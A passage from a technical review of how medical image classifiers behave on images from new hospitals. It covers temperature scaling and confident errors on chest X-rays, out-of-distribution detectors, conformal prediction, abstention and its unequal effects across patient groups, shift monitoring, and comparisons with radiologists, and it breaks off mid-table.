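Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, measured confidence on wrong answers directly. They trained two common designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They used 191,027 frontal chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection for training and tested the networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. For each finding, they fitted a temperature on CheXpert images and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR, using about 1,800 images for pneumothorax and 1,700 for effusion.

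| Network and finding | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Fitted $T$ | Calibration error on MIMIC-CXR, before and after scaling | Confidence on wrong answers, before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.833, 0.864 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.721, 0.764 |
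| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.100, 0.105 | 0.702, 0.741 |

The AUC fell by about 8 and 13 points for pneumothorax and by 7 to 8 points for effusion. When the networks were wrong about pneumothorax, their average confidence was 83% and 79%, and temperature scaling raised it to 86% and 82%. The calibration error hardly changed.

The rise in confidence on wrong answers follows from algebra, so its appearance in all four rows is not strong evidence. A network's confidence in a yes-or-no answer is $\sigma(|z|/T)$, where $z$ is its score and $T$ is the temperature. If $T$ is below 1, this is higher than $\sigma(|z|)$ for every score except zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Scaling doesn't change which answers are wrong, so their average confidence has to rise. Zhang and colleagues describe this mechanism themselves. Their experiment showed that the CheXpert images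 required temperatures below 1, which means that both networks were underconfident at the source.

That finding rests on only 202 images. Pneumothorax appeared in 3.5% of them, or about seven, so a few different patients could have changed the pneumothorax temperatures considerably. Other networks need the opposite correction. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports a fitted temperature of 2.50, which lowers confidence on every wrong answer, at the original clinic and at any other. Temperature scaling therefore makes confident errors worse in one situation, when the network is underconfident on its source images and then makes more mistakes at the hospital that uses it.

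The 202 images were also used to choose the best version of each network during training. This probably inflated the CheXpert scores, so part of the apparent drop in performance in Boston may not be due to the change of hospital. With so few cases, ResNet's AUC for pneumothorax at the source hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that DenseNet detected pneumothorax better on CheXpert and ResNet detected it better on MIMIC-CXR. This is plausible but unproven, because the two networks' intervals overlap. On MIMIC-CXR the interval is 0.795 to 0.875 for ResNet and 0.763 to 0.852 for DenseNet, and the overlap on CheXpert is even larger. Zhang and colleagues do not report a paired comparison, which might still detect a real difference because both networks classified the same images.

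To explain the reversal, the researchers made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each score. In 15 of the 18 cases that DenseNet detected with at least 90% probability, the map centred on the upper right lung. All eight of its equally confident false alarms showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the network used a shortcut, because doctors often insert catheters on the right side and a catheter can puncture the lung.

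These are very few cases, and the explanation fits poorly with the training because the researchers mirrored training images at random, so about half of the right-sided cases appeared on the left. DenseNet could still have learned to look at the side away from the heart, since mirroring moves the heart too.

The MIMIC-CXR labels are also a source of doubt, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports and some will be wrong. When a network is confident and right but the label is wrong, the study counts a confident error. The networks' true confidence on wrong answers could therefore be lower than the table shows.

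### How an average hides confident errors

Because calibration error is an average, it can stay the same when calibration improves for one group of answers and worsens for another. Suppose a network gives 500 answers at 80% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 500 at 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. It is underconfident by 10 points in the first group and overconfident by 10 points in the second, and the calibration error is 0.100.

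| | Before scaling | With $T=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the group that is 90% right | 80% | 85% |
| Confidence in the group that is 60% right | 70% | 74% |
| Calibration error | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Average confidence on the 250 wrong answers | 72% | 76% |

The calibration error falls slightly while the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Most of the mistakes are in the group where the network was already overconfident.

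DenseNet gave 26 Boston images at least a 90% probability of pneumothorax, but according to the labels, eight of them did not show it. A calibrated network would have got at most two or three wrong. The 26 images are only 1.4% of the test set, so the gap of just over 20 points between DenseNet's confidence and its accuracy on them adds only 0.003 to its overall calibration error.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting confidence on wrong answers alongside the calibration error. This is sensible, but the new measure also needs careful interpretation because it depends heavily on how common the disease is.

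### Why rare diseases produce confident misses

Pneumothorax appeared in 5.9% of the Boston images. A program that ignored the image and gave every patient a 5.9% probability of pneumothorax would be perfectly calibrated, because it would answer "no pneumothorax" with 94% confidence and be right 94% of the time. Yet it would miss every case, and each miss would be a confident error.

Real networks do better than this, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. When a disease is rare, a calibrated network gives most patients a low probability, and a patient whose disease is hard to see will usually be among them. High confidence on wrong answers is thus compatible with good calibration. If a network gives answers with confidences $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and is perfectly calibrated, its expected average confidence on wrong answers is roughly

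$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}{\sum_i(1-c_i)}.$$

For example, a calibrated network that gives 900 answers at 98% confidence and 100 at 70% will make about 18 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. Its average confidence on those errors is about 80%, close to what Zhang and colleagues measured for pneumothorax.

ResNet's calibration error was much lower for pneumothorax (0.022) than for effusion (0.181), but its confidence on wrong answers was higher for pneumothorax (0.833 against 0.721). Someone who looked only at confidence on wrong answers would conclude that the pneumothorax probabilities were less reliable.

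ResNet's calibration for pneumothorax was also better in Boston than on CheXpert, where its error was 0.080. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the higher prevalence in Boston offset the network's underconfidence. Some of the improvement may come from the size of the test sets, because the CheXpert set has only 202 images, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate the calibration error in a set that small.

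Well-calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. The Brier score reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so lower is better. The program that gives everybody 5.9% would score 0.056 in Boston. ResNet scored 0.049 and DenseNet 0.057. DenseNet could rank patients usefully (its AUC was 0.81), but its risk estimates were about as accurate as the prevalence alone.

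### Retina, thyroid and pathology images

Studies of other organs have found both large and small calibration errors on outside images. *CalibCause* (2026) describes a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Its accuracy was 62% on one outside collection and 69% on another, with calibration errors of 0.130 and 0.195 respectively. Calibration was worse on the collection where accuracy was higher, so one cannot be inferred from the other. If the 0.195 error was entirely overconfidence, the network's average confidence was about 88% when 69% of its answers were right. Its mistakes were often about the exact grade, and it still detected 93% and 98% of the patients in the two collections who needed referral.

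*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for networks that sort retinal images into nine classes. It compares two ways of combining several networks, a weighted mix and a vote, on two outside collections. All calibration errors were between 0.046 and 0.083, within the range that Guo and colleagues found typical for uncorrected networks on familiar data. The vote was better calibrated on one collection and the mix on the other, so a hospital could not have known beforehand which to prefer.

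*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested a combination of networks, unchanged, on 614 outside images. Its predictions were still unreliable, with an AUC of 0.787 and a calibration error of 0.19. It detected 82% of malignant nodules but correctly identified only 57% of benign ones.

Calibration can also fail within a single collection of images. *SCALE* (2026) tested eight large pretrained pathology networks and grouped the images by how much pathologists agreed on the diagnosis. All eight networks had markedly higher calibration error on the images pathologists disagreed about. Doctors most need a reliable confidence score for these images, but the score is also hardest to assess on them because the "correct" answer may be the opinion of a narrow majority. *SCALE* notes that studies of such networks almost never report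 calibration.

### What improves confidence at a new hospital

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of remedies in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Four were medical: mammograms from different scanners, retinal photographs from different countries, lymph node samples with different stains, and chest X-rays, again moving from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, with 25,000 test images.

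Networks that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated on shifted images than those trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, also consistently improved calibration. Ovadia and colleagues had found ensembles the most robust method, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The thyroid result shows that an ensemble can still be badly calibrated at a new site, although a single network might have done worse.

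The most effective correction for a single network was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used for fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one for every ten medical images and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. The penalty on such a photograph is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, so the photographs raise the temperature and lower confidence on all images. This might have prevented the low temperatures in Zhang and colleagues' study, though nobody has tested it there.

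Lower confidence has a drawback, because on several tasks the networks with the best calibration on shifted images had worse calibration on familiar ones. The texture photographs also often made ensembles worse. A developer who sells one network to many hospitals may accept some underconfidence at the original hospital in return for fewer confident errors elsewhere, but the original hospital does not benefit.

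Other researchers change the training instead. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters fine detail out of training images, on the theory that differences between sites mostly affect such detail. This cut calibration error by 40% on lymph node samples, without using images from the new hospitals. The method may be less suited to diseases whose signs are fine details.

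A hospital can also refit the temperature on its own images, but it then needs reliable diagnoses for them. Penso found that wrong labels disturb calibration more than they disturb training, which is a concern for X-ray collections labelled by software. He also found that existing methods for calibrating a network without labels from the new site often fail when the sites differ greatly. Similarly, in the retinal study with nine classes, corrections that used unlabelled images to estimate the new mix of diseases helped some single networks but generally lowered the accuracy of the combined ones.

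For a yes-or-no finding, even a perfectly fitted temperature does not change which answers are more confident than others, because temperature scaling divides every score by the same number. If doctors can review only the 200 least confident answers out of 1,000, they will see the same 200 patients at any temperature, and a patient whose disease the network confidently missed will not be among them.

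## Trials of methods that detect unfamiliar images or abstain

When a classifier is confidently wrong, its confidence score gives a doctor no reason to check the result, so researchers have looked for other warning signs. Their methods usually detect images that are very different from the training data, such as a scan of the wrong organ. They are much less reliable when the difference is subtle or the image shows a disease that was not in the training data. Most of this evidence comes from tests on stored images, which don't measure whether the methods help patients.

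### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the network's ordinary confidence, which is its highest class probability. For example, the detector might flag images for which this probability is below 70%. This score needs no extra computation, but it misses unfamiliar images that the network classifies with high confidence.

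The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features, the list of numbers $h(x)$ that its last layer turns into class scores. Developers calculate the average features $\mu_k$ of the training images in each class $k$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score of a new image is its distance from the nearest class average:

$$d(x)=\min_k\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)}.$$

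The matrix scales each difference by how much that feature normally varies. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image 5 units from the average on the first feature alone has a distance of 5, while an image 5 units from the average on the second alone has a distance of 1.

Comparing a new image directly with the training images might work better, but a hospital that buys a classifier rarely receives those images because of privacy, ownership and size. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the training images with the developer. For each new image, it trains a separate network to tell that image apart from the training images. An unusual image is easy to tell apart and takes few rounds of training, so the method uses the number of rounds as its score.

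The hospital trains on the new image while the developer trains on the old ones. After each round they combine their weights, with the developer's counting for 80%, and continue from the result. Training stops once the network has recognised the new image five times in a row and classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly. Random cropping and flipping make it harder for the network to memorise the new image.

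The researchers trained classifiers on images without a certain artefact, then tested whether detectors flagged images that had it. Images with the artefact are the positive cases for the AUCs in the table.

| Artefact | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance | DIsoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker on a chest X-ray | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Ruler in a skin photograph | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
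| Text on a breast ultrasound image | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

DIsoN had the highest AUC of the eight methods in all three tests, but it would still cause many false alarms. A threshold that caught 95% of the pacemaker images would also have flagged about 61% of the ordinary X-rays. The method takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. At the slower speed, 400 images would take more than a day. The study measured only whether the methods detected the artefacts. A network may still make the correct diagnosis from an X-ray that shows a pacemaker, in which case flagging the image prevents no error.

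### Wrong organs and unknown diseases

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 collections of medical images. They trained three classifiers, one each to identify dividing cells, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI scans. For each classifier, they assembled easy tests with images from a different medical field or body part, and hard tests with images closer to the training data.

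| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | AUC, highest class probability | AUC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells | Easy: cervical and breast cell samples | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Dividing cells | Hard: other tumour types | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Surgical instruments | Easy: bowel polyps, eye operations | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Surgical instruments | Hard: other instruments and operations | 0.50 | 0.76 |
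| Alzheimer's disease | Easy: hearts and abdomens | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Hard: strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | 0.54 | 0.96 |

On the hard tests, the highest class probability had an average AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.79. The Mahalanobis distance perfectly separated brains from hearts and abdomens, but images that differ greatly from the training images can still go undetected. The surgical network was usually more confident about bowel polyps and eye operations than about the gallbladder surgery it was trained on, so the AUC for the highest class probability was below 0.5 there. In one of the hard tests, the network was on average 94% confident when it labelled a robotic instrument in a pig's kidney operation as a "grasper", compared with 79% for that label on familiar images.

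The brain scans are the closest test of how a classifier handles an unknown disease. The network was trained only on scans of healthy brains and of brains with Alzheimer's disease. When it classified a scan as healthy, its outputs were nearly identical for familiar scans and for scans of stroke patients, so a doctor could not have used its confidence to spot the strokes.

The Mahalanobis distance did far better on these hard brain scans, but it may have flagged them because of how they were made rather than because of the diseases. The stroke and tumour scans came from other collections, and the method also had an AUC of 0.96 for scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients made with a different scanner or MRI setting.

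A more elaborate version of the Mahalanobis distance, which combines features from many layers of the network, reached an average AUC of 0.96 on the hard tests. Gutbrod and colleagues call this result potentially misleading. The early layers respond to edges and colours, which differ between scanners and laboratories. The detector separated familiar cells almost perfectly from tumour cells of another species that came from a different scanner and institution. It did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and institution as the familiar cells. An unknown disease at a hospital that supplied the training images would be similarly difficult to detect, because the equipment would be familiar. The method also needs examples of unfamiliar images for tuning, and none are available for an undiscovered disease.

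Wagner and colleagues used the same cell images to test DIsoN, which compares images directly with the training images. Its average AUC was 0.98 on the easy tests and 0.69 on the hard ones, so direct comparison reduced the problem but did not solve it.

A developer also cannot choose a detector by its results on ordinary photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues found that methods based on class probabilities did relatively well on photographs, while methods based on internal features did better on medical images. They suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep the features of each class closer together. Their results fit the theoretical finding that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar image.

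### Detecting a shift and avoiding a mistake

Developers usually build a detector on the network that makes the diagnosis. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested whether that network is the best choice for fetal ultrasound. Their main network sorted images into views of the abdomen, brain, thigh bone and chest. They trained other networks on the same images to identify the scanner model, the image type or the mother's weight group. For each of these four tasks, they trained five networks with each of eight methods of measuring uncertainty, giving 160 networks to compare.

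The best network for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the kind of shift. The networks that had learned to identify the scanner worked best with almost every method on images from other hospitals, including lower-quality images from African clinics. The main network was the best by far on images of other body parts from the original source. Identifying a scanner requires attention to texture and noise, while identifying a body part requires attention to anatomy.

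The researchers then let the main network abstain on the images with the highest uncertainty and measured its accuracy on the rest. The scanner networks did worse than the main network at this task, although they had been better at detecting images from other hospitals. An image may be easy or hard to classify whether or not its scanner is familiar. A hospital therefore needs one measure to detect when its images have changed and another to decide which answers a doctor should check.

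### Ensembles and referral to a doctor

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of separately trained networks, can also help select cases for a doctor to review, because disagreement between the networks is a sign of uncertainty.

Suppose five networks give a patient probabilities of pneumonia of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.13 and 0.10. Each network is at least 87% confident in its answer, but the average probability is 0.60. A hospital that refers every case below 80% confidence to a doctor would refer this patient if it used the average, but not if it used any one of the networks alone. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can change which patients have the least certain predictions, so it can change which patients a doctor sees.

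An ensemble cannot expose a mistake that all its members make. If all five networks rely on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, they may all confidently miss the condition in an untreated patient, who has no drain. Random starting weights make the networks differ somewhat, but they still learn from the same images, which contain the same shortcuts.

Ensembles do less well in tests of selecting cases for referral than in tests of calibration. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, cite comparisons in which more elaborate uncertainty methods, including ensembles, did not consistently beat the confidence of a single network. Both results can hold because better calibration does not ensure that wrong answers receive the lowest confidence.

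Monte Carlo dropout, an alternative that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. In Gutbrod and colleagues' hard tests, its average AUC was 0.53, the same as the ordinary class probability's.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. Suppose a skin classifier chooses between mole, melanoma and keratosis (a harmless growth), and a hospital wants the list to be right at least 80% of the time. In the simplest version, the developers do the following:

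1. They take nine images with known diagnoses that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. They score each image as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. They multiply the number of images plus one by the target, which gives $10\times0.8=8$, and take the eighth score, 0.60, as the limit.
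4. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.60, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40.

If the network gives a patient 0.52 for mole, 0.43 for melanoma and 0.05 for keratosis, the list is "mole or melanoma". If it gives 0.90 for mole, the list contains only "mole".

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same population as the nine calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible positions among them. The chance that it is one of the eight lowest is therefore 80%. In general, for a list $C(X)$ and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$,

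$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The method requires only that the new cases and the calibration cases be exchangeable, meaning statistically interchangeable. The network does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, although a poor one will produce long lists. A case of an unseen kind breaks the exchangeability assumption. If a patient has a disease outside the network's classes, no list can contain the right answer.

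Mehrtens and colleagues tested the guarantee on a network that detects tumours in lymph node images. It held for new images from the three clinics that supplied the training data but failed at two other clinics. It also failed when the researchers kept the original images and changed only the proportions of the two classes. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. A hospital can also recalibrate on its own images, but it needs their diagnoses first.

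Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across patients. On a collection of images of seven skin conditions, the lists contained the right answer more often than the guaranteed rate for ordinary moles, the most common class, but less often for every other class, including melanoma. Developers can calibrate each class separately, but they then need enough calibration images of every rare disease.

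The lists are least useful for yes-or-no questions, because the only possible lists that name a diagnosis are "disease", "no disease" and "either". Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a classifier could meet a 90% guarantee by giving 80% of patients a correct single answer, 10% a wrong one and 10% the answer "either". A classifier that answered "either" for 90% of patients and was wrong about the other 10% would also meet it, so meeting the guarantee does not show that a classifier is useful.

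Some researchers have tried to make the lists more dependable for difficult images. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, start from a common method that adds diagnoses in order of probability and penalises long lists. If $p_{(1)},p_{(2)},\dots$ are the class probabilities from highest to lowest, the score of the class in position $k$ is

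$$s=\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_{(j)}+\lambda\max(0,\,k-k_0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $k_0$ is the length at which it begins. Developers often choose the $\lambda$ that gives the shortest lists. Octadion and colleagues sort the lists by length and choose the $\lambda$ for which the worst group comes closest to the promised rate.

The test used 17,778 CT images of 11 organs, with a target of 90%. The usual choice of $\lambda$ gave more than one answer for only ten images, and four of those lists omitted the right organ. The adaptive choice gave more than one answer for 1,244 images, and about 95% of those lists included the right organ. It also reduced the number of wrong single answers from about 1,200 to about 690.

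For confident errors, the fall in wrong single answers matters more than the 60% success rate on ten images that the researchers emphasise. However, the new selection rule may have contributed little to this fall. It selected a penalty of zero in every variation tried as a robustness check, so removing the penalty would have had the same effect. The images were only 28 pixels wide, and none came from a changed population. The researchers describe the rule as a heuristic without a guarantee for each group.

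### Abstention and its unequal effects

A classifier that abstains answers only when its confidence $c$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and passes every other case to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\mathbb{P}(c\ge\tau),\qquad \text{error}(\tau)=\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong}\mid c\ge\tau).$$

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers. A plot of error rate against coverage at every confidence threshold shows how many cases doctors would have to take over to reach a given error rate. If confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the classifier answers fewer cases.

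Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that choose the threshold so that accuracy on the answered cases meets a target with high probability. They warn against accepting only the cases for which conformal prediction lists a single diagnosis, because its guarantee does not apply to those cases separately. The threshold methods assume that the population stays the same, and they can need many labelled cases. On the lymph node images, 10,000 calibration images supported higher guaranteed accuracies than 1,000.

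The curve for some patients can be very different from the curve for all patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube instead of the fluid, as happened with collapsed lungs. The researchers divided patients by whether they had the condition and whether they had a tube or other device.

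In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the network abstained more. On the X-rays, accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily, because the network was more often wrong when it was more confident. Jones and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the same numbers of right and wrong answers were spread across patients regardless of group. The real networks did substantially worse than this for the worst group.

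They explain the pattern using the margin, which is the confidence when an answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Their confidence scale starts at zero for a 50% probability. Suppose the margins in two groups of patients follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 in the large group and −0.25 in the small group. The large group makes up 90% of patients, and the network abstains when its confidence is below 1.

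| | Large group | Small group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everyone | 84% | 40% | 80% |
| Share answered with abstention | 52% | 33% | 50% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 96% | 32% | 91% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by 11 points but lowers accuracy in the small group by 8 points. With bell curves of this kind, abstention helps groups that start above 50% accuracy and harms those that start below. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for symmetric margins, the effect depends on the starting accuracy and the shape of the curve.

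With abstention, the small group still receives fewer wrong answers in total. The network is wrong about 23 of every 100 patients in the group, rather than 60, because it leaves 67 of the cases to doctors. But doctors who know that the network answers only when it is confident may trust those 23 wrong answers more.

Jones and colleagues partly solved this problem with a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group. When models were trained this way, abstention improved accuracy for every group. Developers must know the groups during training, so the method could help patients without chest tubes but not patients with a disease that nobody has labelled.

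### Checking images before the network reads them

Simpler checks can prevent some mistakes. Many chest X-ray classifiers accept only frontal views, and the software may rely on a text tag in the image file to select them. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* describes a system that incorrectly processed a side view, and recommends checking the image itself because people make mistakes in the tags.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that only 56.5% of the image files had a description that named the view. Of those descriptions, 2.9% would have led a program to treat a side view as a frontal one.

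The pipeline's own tool for detecting poor images missed about two-thirds of them (sensitivity 34.0%, specificity 96.7%). Most of the missed images had scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one collection. When the researchers excluded images with those faults, the tool caught every remaining poor image, including blurred and low-contrast ones. A quality check can therefore miss faults its developers did not anticipate, even if it reliably detects the ones they did. It would also accept a sharp, well-exposed X-ray of an unknown disease.

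The researchers built the pipeline to help developers clean large datasets, and they plan to demonstrate its benefits in deployment. Eye clinics in Thailand have already used a different system that rejects poor images.

### Watching a hospital's whole stream of images

Checks on single images can miss a gradual change that affects many patients slightly. *RAISE* (2023), a radiology AI framework separate from Kelly and colleagues' review of the same name, recommends also monitoring the whole patient population. This is difficult because most recent images have no confirmed diagnosis yet.

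Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, estimate accuracy from the network's outputs alone. One of the methods they build on uses labelled images from the original hospital to find a confidence threshold. If the network classifies 90% of those images correctly, and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If only 78% of the images at a new hospital have a confidence above 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

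Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so Li and colleagues estimated accuracy using a separate confidence threshold for each predicted class. They tested this on skin images from seven outside collections and on small everyday photographs with artificial distortions. With temperature scaling added, separate thresholds reduced the average error of the accuracy estimate from 4.5 to 2.9 percentage points.

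Estimates of sensitivity were much worse. Their average error across the methods tested fell from 20 points to 15, which is still too large to tell whether a network has begun to miss more disease. These figures combine the skin images with the photographs, so they do not measure how accurate the estimates would be in a clinic.

The estimates are also least reliable where confident errors are most common. If 20 patients have a disease absent from the training data and the network gives all of them a confident wrong answer, this method counts all 20 as correct. Li and colleagues concentrate on changes in how images are made, where falling confidence is a more plausible sign of error.

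A hospital can also test whether its images have changed by training a second network to distinguish a batch of recent images from an older batch, then testing that network on images it has not seen. If the two batches come from the same population, the network can do no better than chance. It would get at least 60 out of 100 right by luck about 3% of the time. With 1,000 images, getting at least 530 right would be about as unlikely, so larger batches can reveal subtler changes.

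Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated surveillance with three deep learning detection methods. They were concerned with products that end up mostly in hospitals with poorer images or a different mix of ethnic groups. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) applied shift detection to photographs from screening for diabetic eye disease. It warns that an unnoticed increase in patients for whom a network performs poorly could cause more harm even if the network has not changed.

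Both studies used existing images, so neither shows how surveillance would work in a working clinic. Testing a batch of images also cannot protect an individual patient, because one person with an unknown disease among 1,000 others barely alters the batch, and an alarm does not identify the patients at risk. An alarm may also be unnecessary, since a new scanner can change every image without making the diagnoses less accurate.

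For continuous monitoring, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, a standard tool in manufacturing. Staff plot a figure such as the network's weekly average confidence and investigate when it leaves its normal range. A narrower range gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If a chart has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, it will average one about every two years, but a hospital with 50 such charts would average one every two weeks.

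*TRIAGE* (2026) warns that averages can also hide a problem in a small group. If the network's confidence falls by 10 points for 5% of patients, the overall average falls by only half a point. Separate charts for each group would make the fall easier to see, but they need more patients and produce more false alarms.

Some changes do not appear in the images. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a network that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccines were available. After vaccination became widespread, it would have greatly overestimated the risk. Two patients with similar X-rays could have had very different prospects, so a detector that examined only the images could miss the change. A hospital would find the change by comparing predictions with patients' outcomes, but staff must keep labelling recent cases to do this, which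 the paper describes as difficult in practice.

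## Experiments with radiologists

When a network makes a confident error and no safeguard flags the image, the doctor who reads it is the last check. Some experiments compare radiologists with machines on hard or unfamiliar images, and others give radiologists wrong advice to see whether they notice. Qualified radiologists have mostly outperformed machines on the hard images. They also catch many, but far from all, of a machine's errors, and beginners usually catch fewer.

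### A commercial product in a mock examination

To qualify in the UK, radiologists must pass an examination with a "rapid reporting" session, in which they read 30 X-rays in 35 minutes and must get at least 27 right. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave ten mock versions of this session to 26 radiologists who had passed the real one within the past year. They also tested Smarturgences, a software product already used in European hospitals, on the same 300 X-rays, all of which were new to it. About half of the X-rays were normal.

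The product's developers had trained it on more than 600,000 chest and musculoskeletal X-rays to find seven kinds of abnormality, such as fractures and collapsed lungs. It was not certified for the skull, spine or abdomen, and 42 of the 300 X-rays were outside its scope. The table leaves out the X-rays it could not interpret.

| | Product | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.1% |
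| Specificity | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 84.8% |

Under this generous marking scheme, the product passed two of the ten examinations, while the average radiologist passed four. When the researchers counted every X-ray the product could not interpret as a wrong answer, its accuracy was 68.7% and it passed none.

The product handled unfamiliar body parts well, returning no result for 41 of the 42 X-rays outside its scope. The exception was a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen, on which it marked a collapsed lung and labelled the finding uncertain. But it missed an unfamiliar disease in a familiar body part. One X-ray of a pelvis showed Paget's disease, which enlarges and deforms bone. The product had not been trained on it and reported a normal pelvis, while 25 of the 26 radiologists recognised the disease. A single image proves little, but the result fits the trials of detectors,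 in which images of the wrong organ were usually easier to flag than unknown diseases.

The product also labels each abnormality it finds as certain or uncertain. Its "certain" findings were correct more often (92 of 104, or 88%) than its uncertain ones (20 of 39, or 51%). But the 88% depends on half of the X-rays being abnormal. If 50 of every 1,000 patients had an abnormality and the error rates stayed the same, the product would give about 34 correct "certain" findings and 91 wrong ones, so only 27% would be correct. The share would probably be higher in everyday work, because the mock examinations were harder.

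The radiologists and the product often made different mistakes. The product was right about 10 of the 20 X-rays that most of the radiologists got wrong, and wrong about 14 of the 148 that more than 90% of the radiologists got right. A radiologist could therefore benefit from using the product, but only by judging correctly when to believe it. The radiologists in the study slightly overestimated it, expecting it to do almost as well as they did and to beat them in three of the ten examinations.

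The researchers used mock examinations because the Royal College would not release old papers. The lead author had created them earlier as revision material for trainees. The radiologists read the images remotely and without supervision. The product tested is several years old. The company Harrison.ai states in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* that its own newer model was the only system it evaluated that met the pass standard in a simulated examination.

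### General-purpose models on difficult cases

Some doctors and patients now show scans to chatbots. Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of classes, a chatbot writes its diagnosis in words. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 50 difficult cases, each with a single diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

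In November 2025, the same group's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported results for a sixth model on the same cases, with the same instructions. The higher of the model's two scores is an average of three runs through Google's API, with the model set to reason at length.

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 83% |
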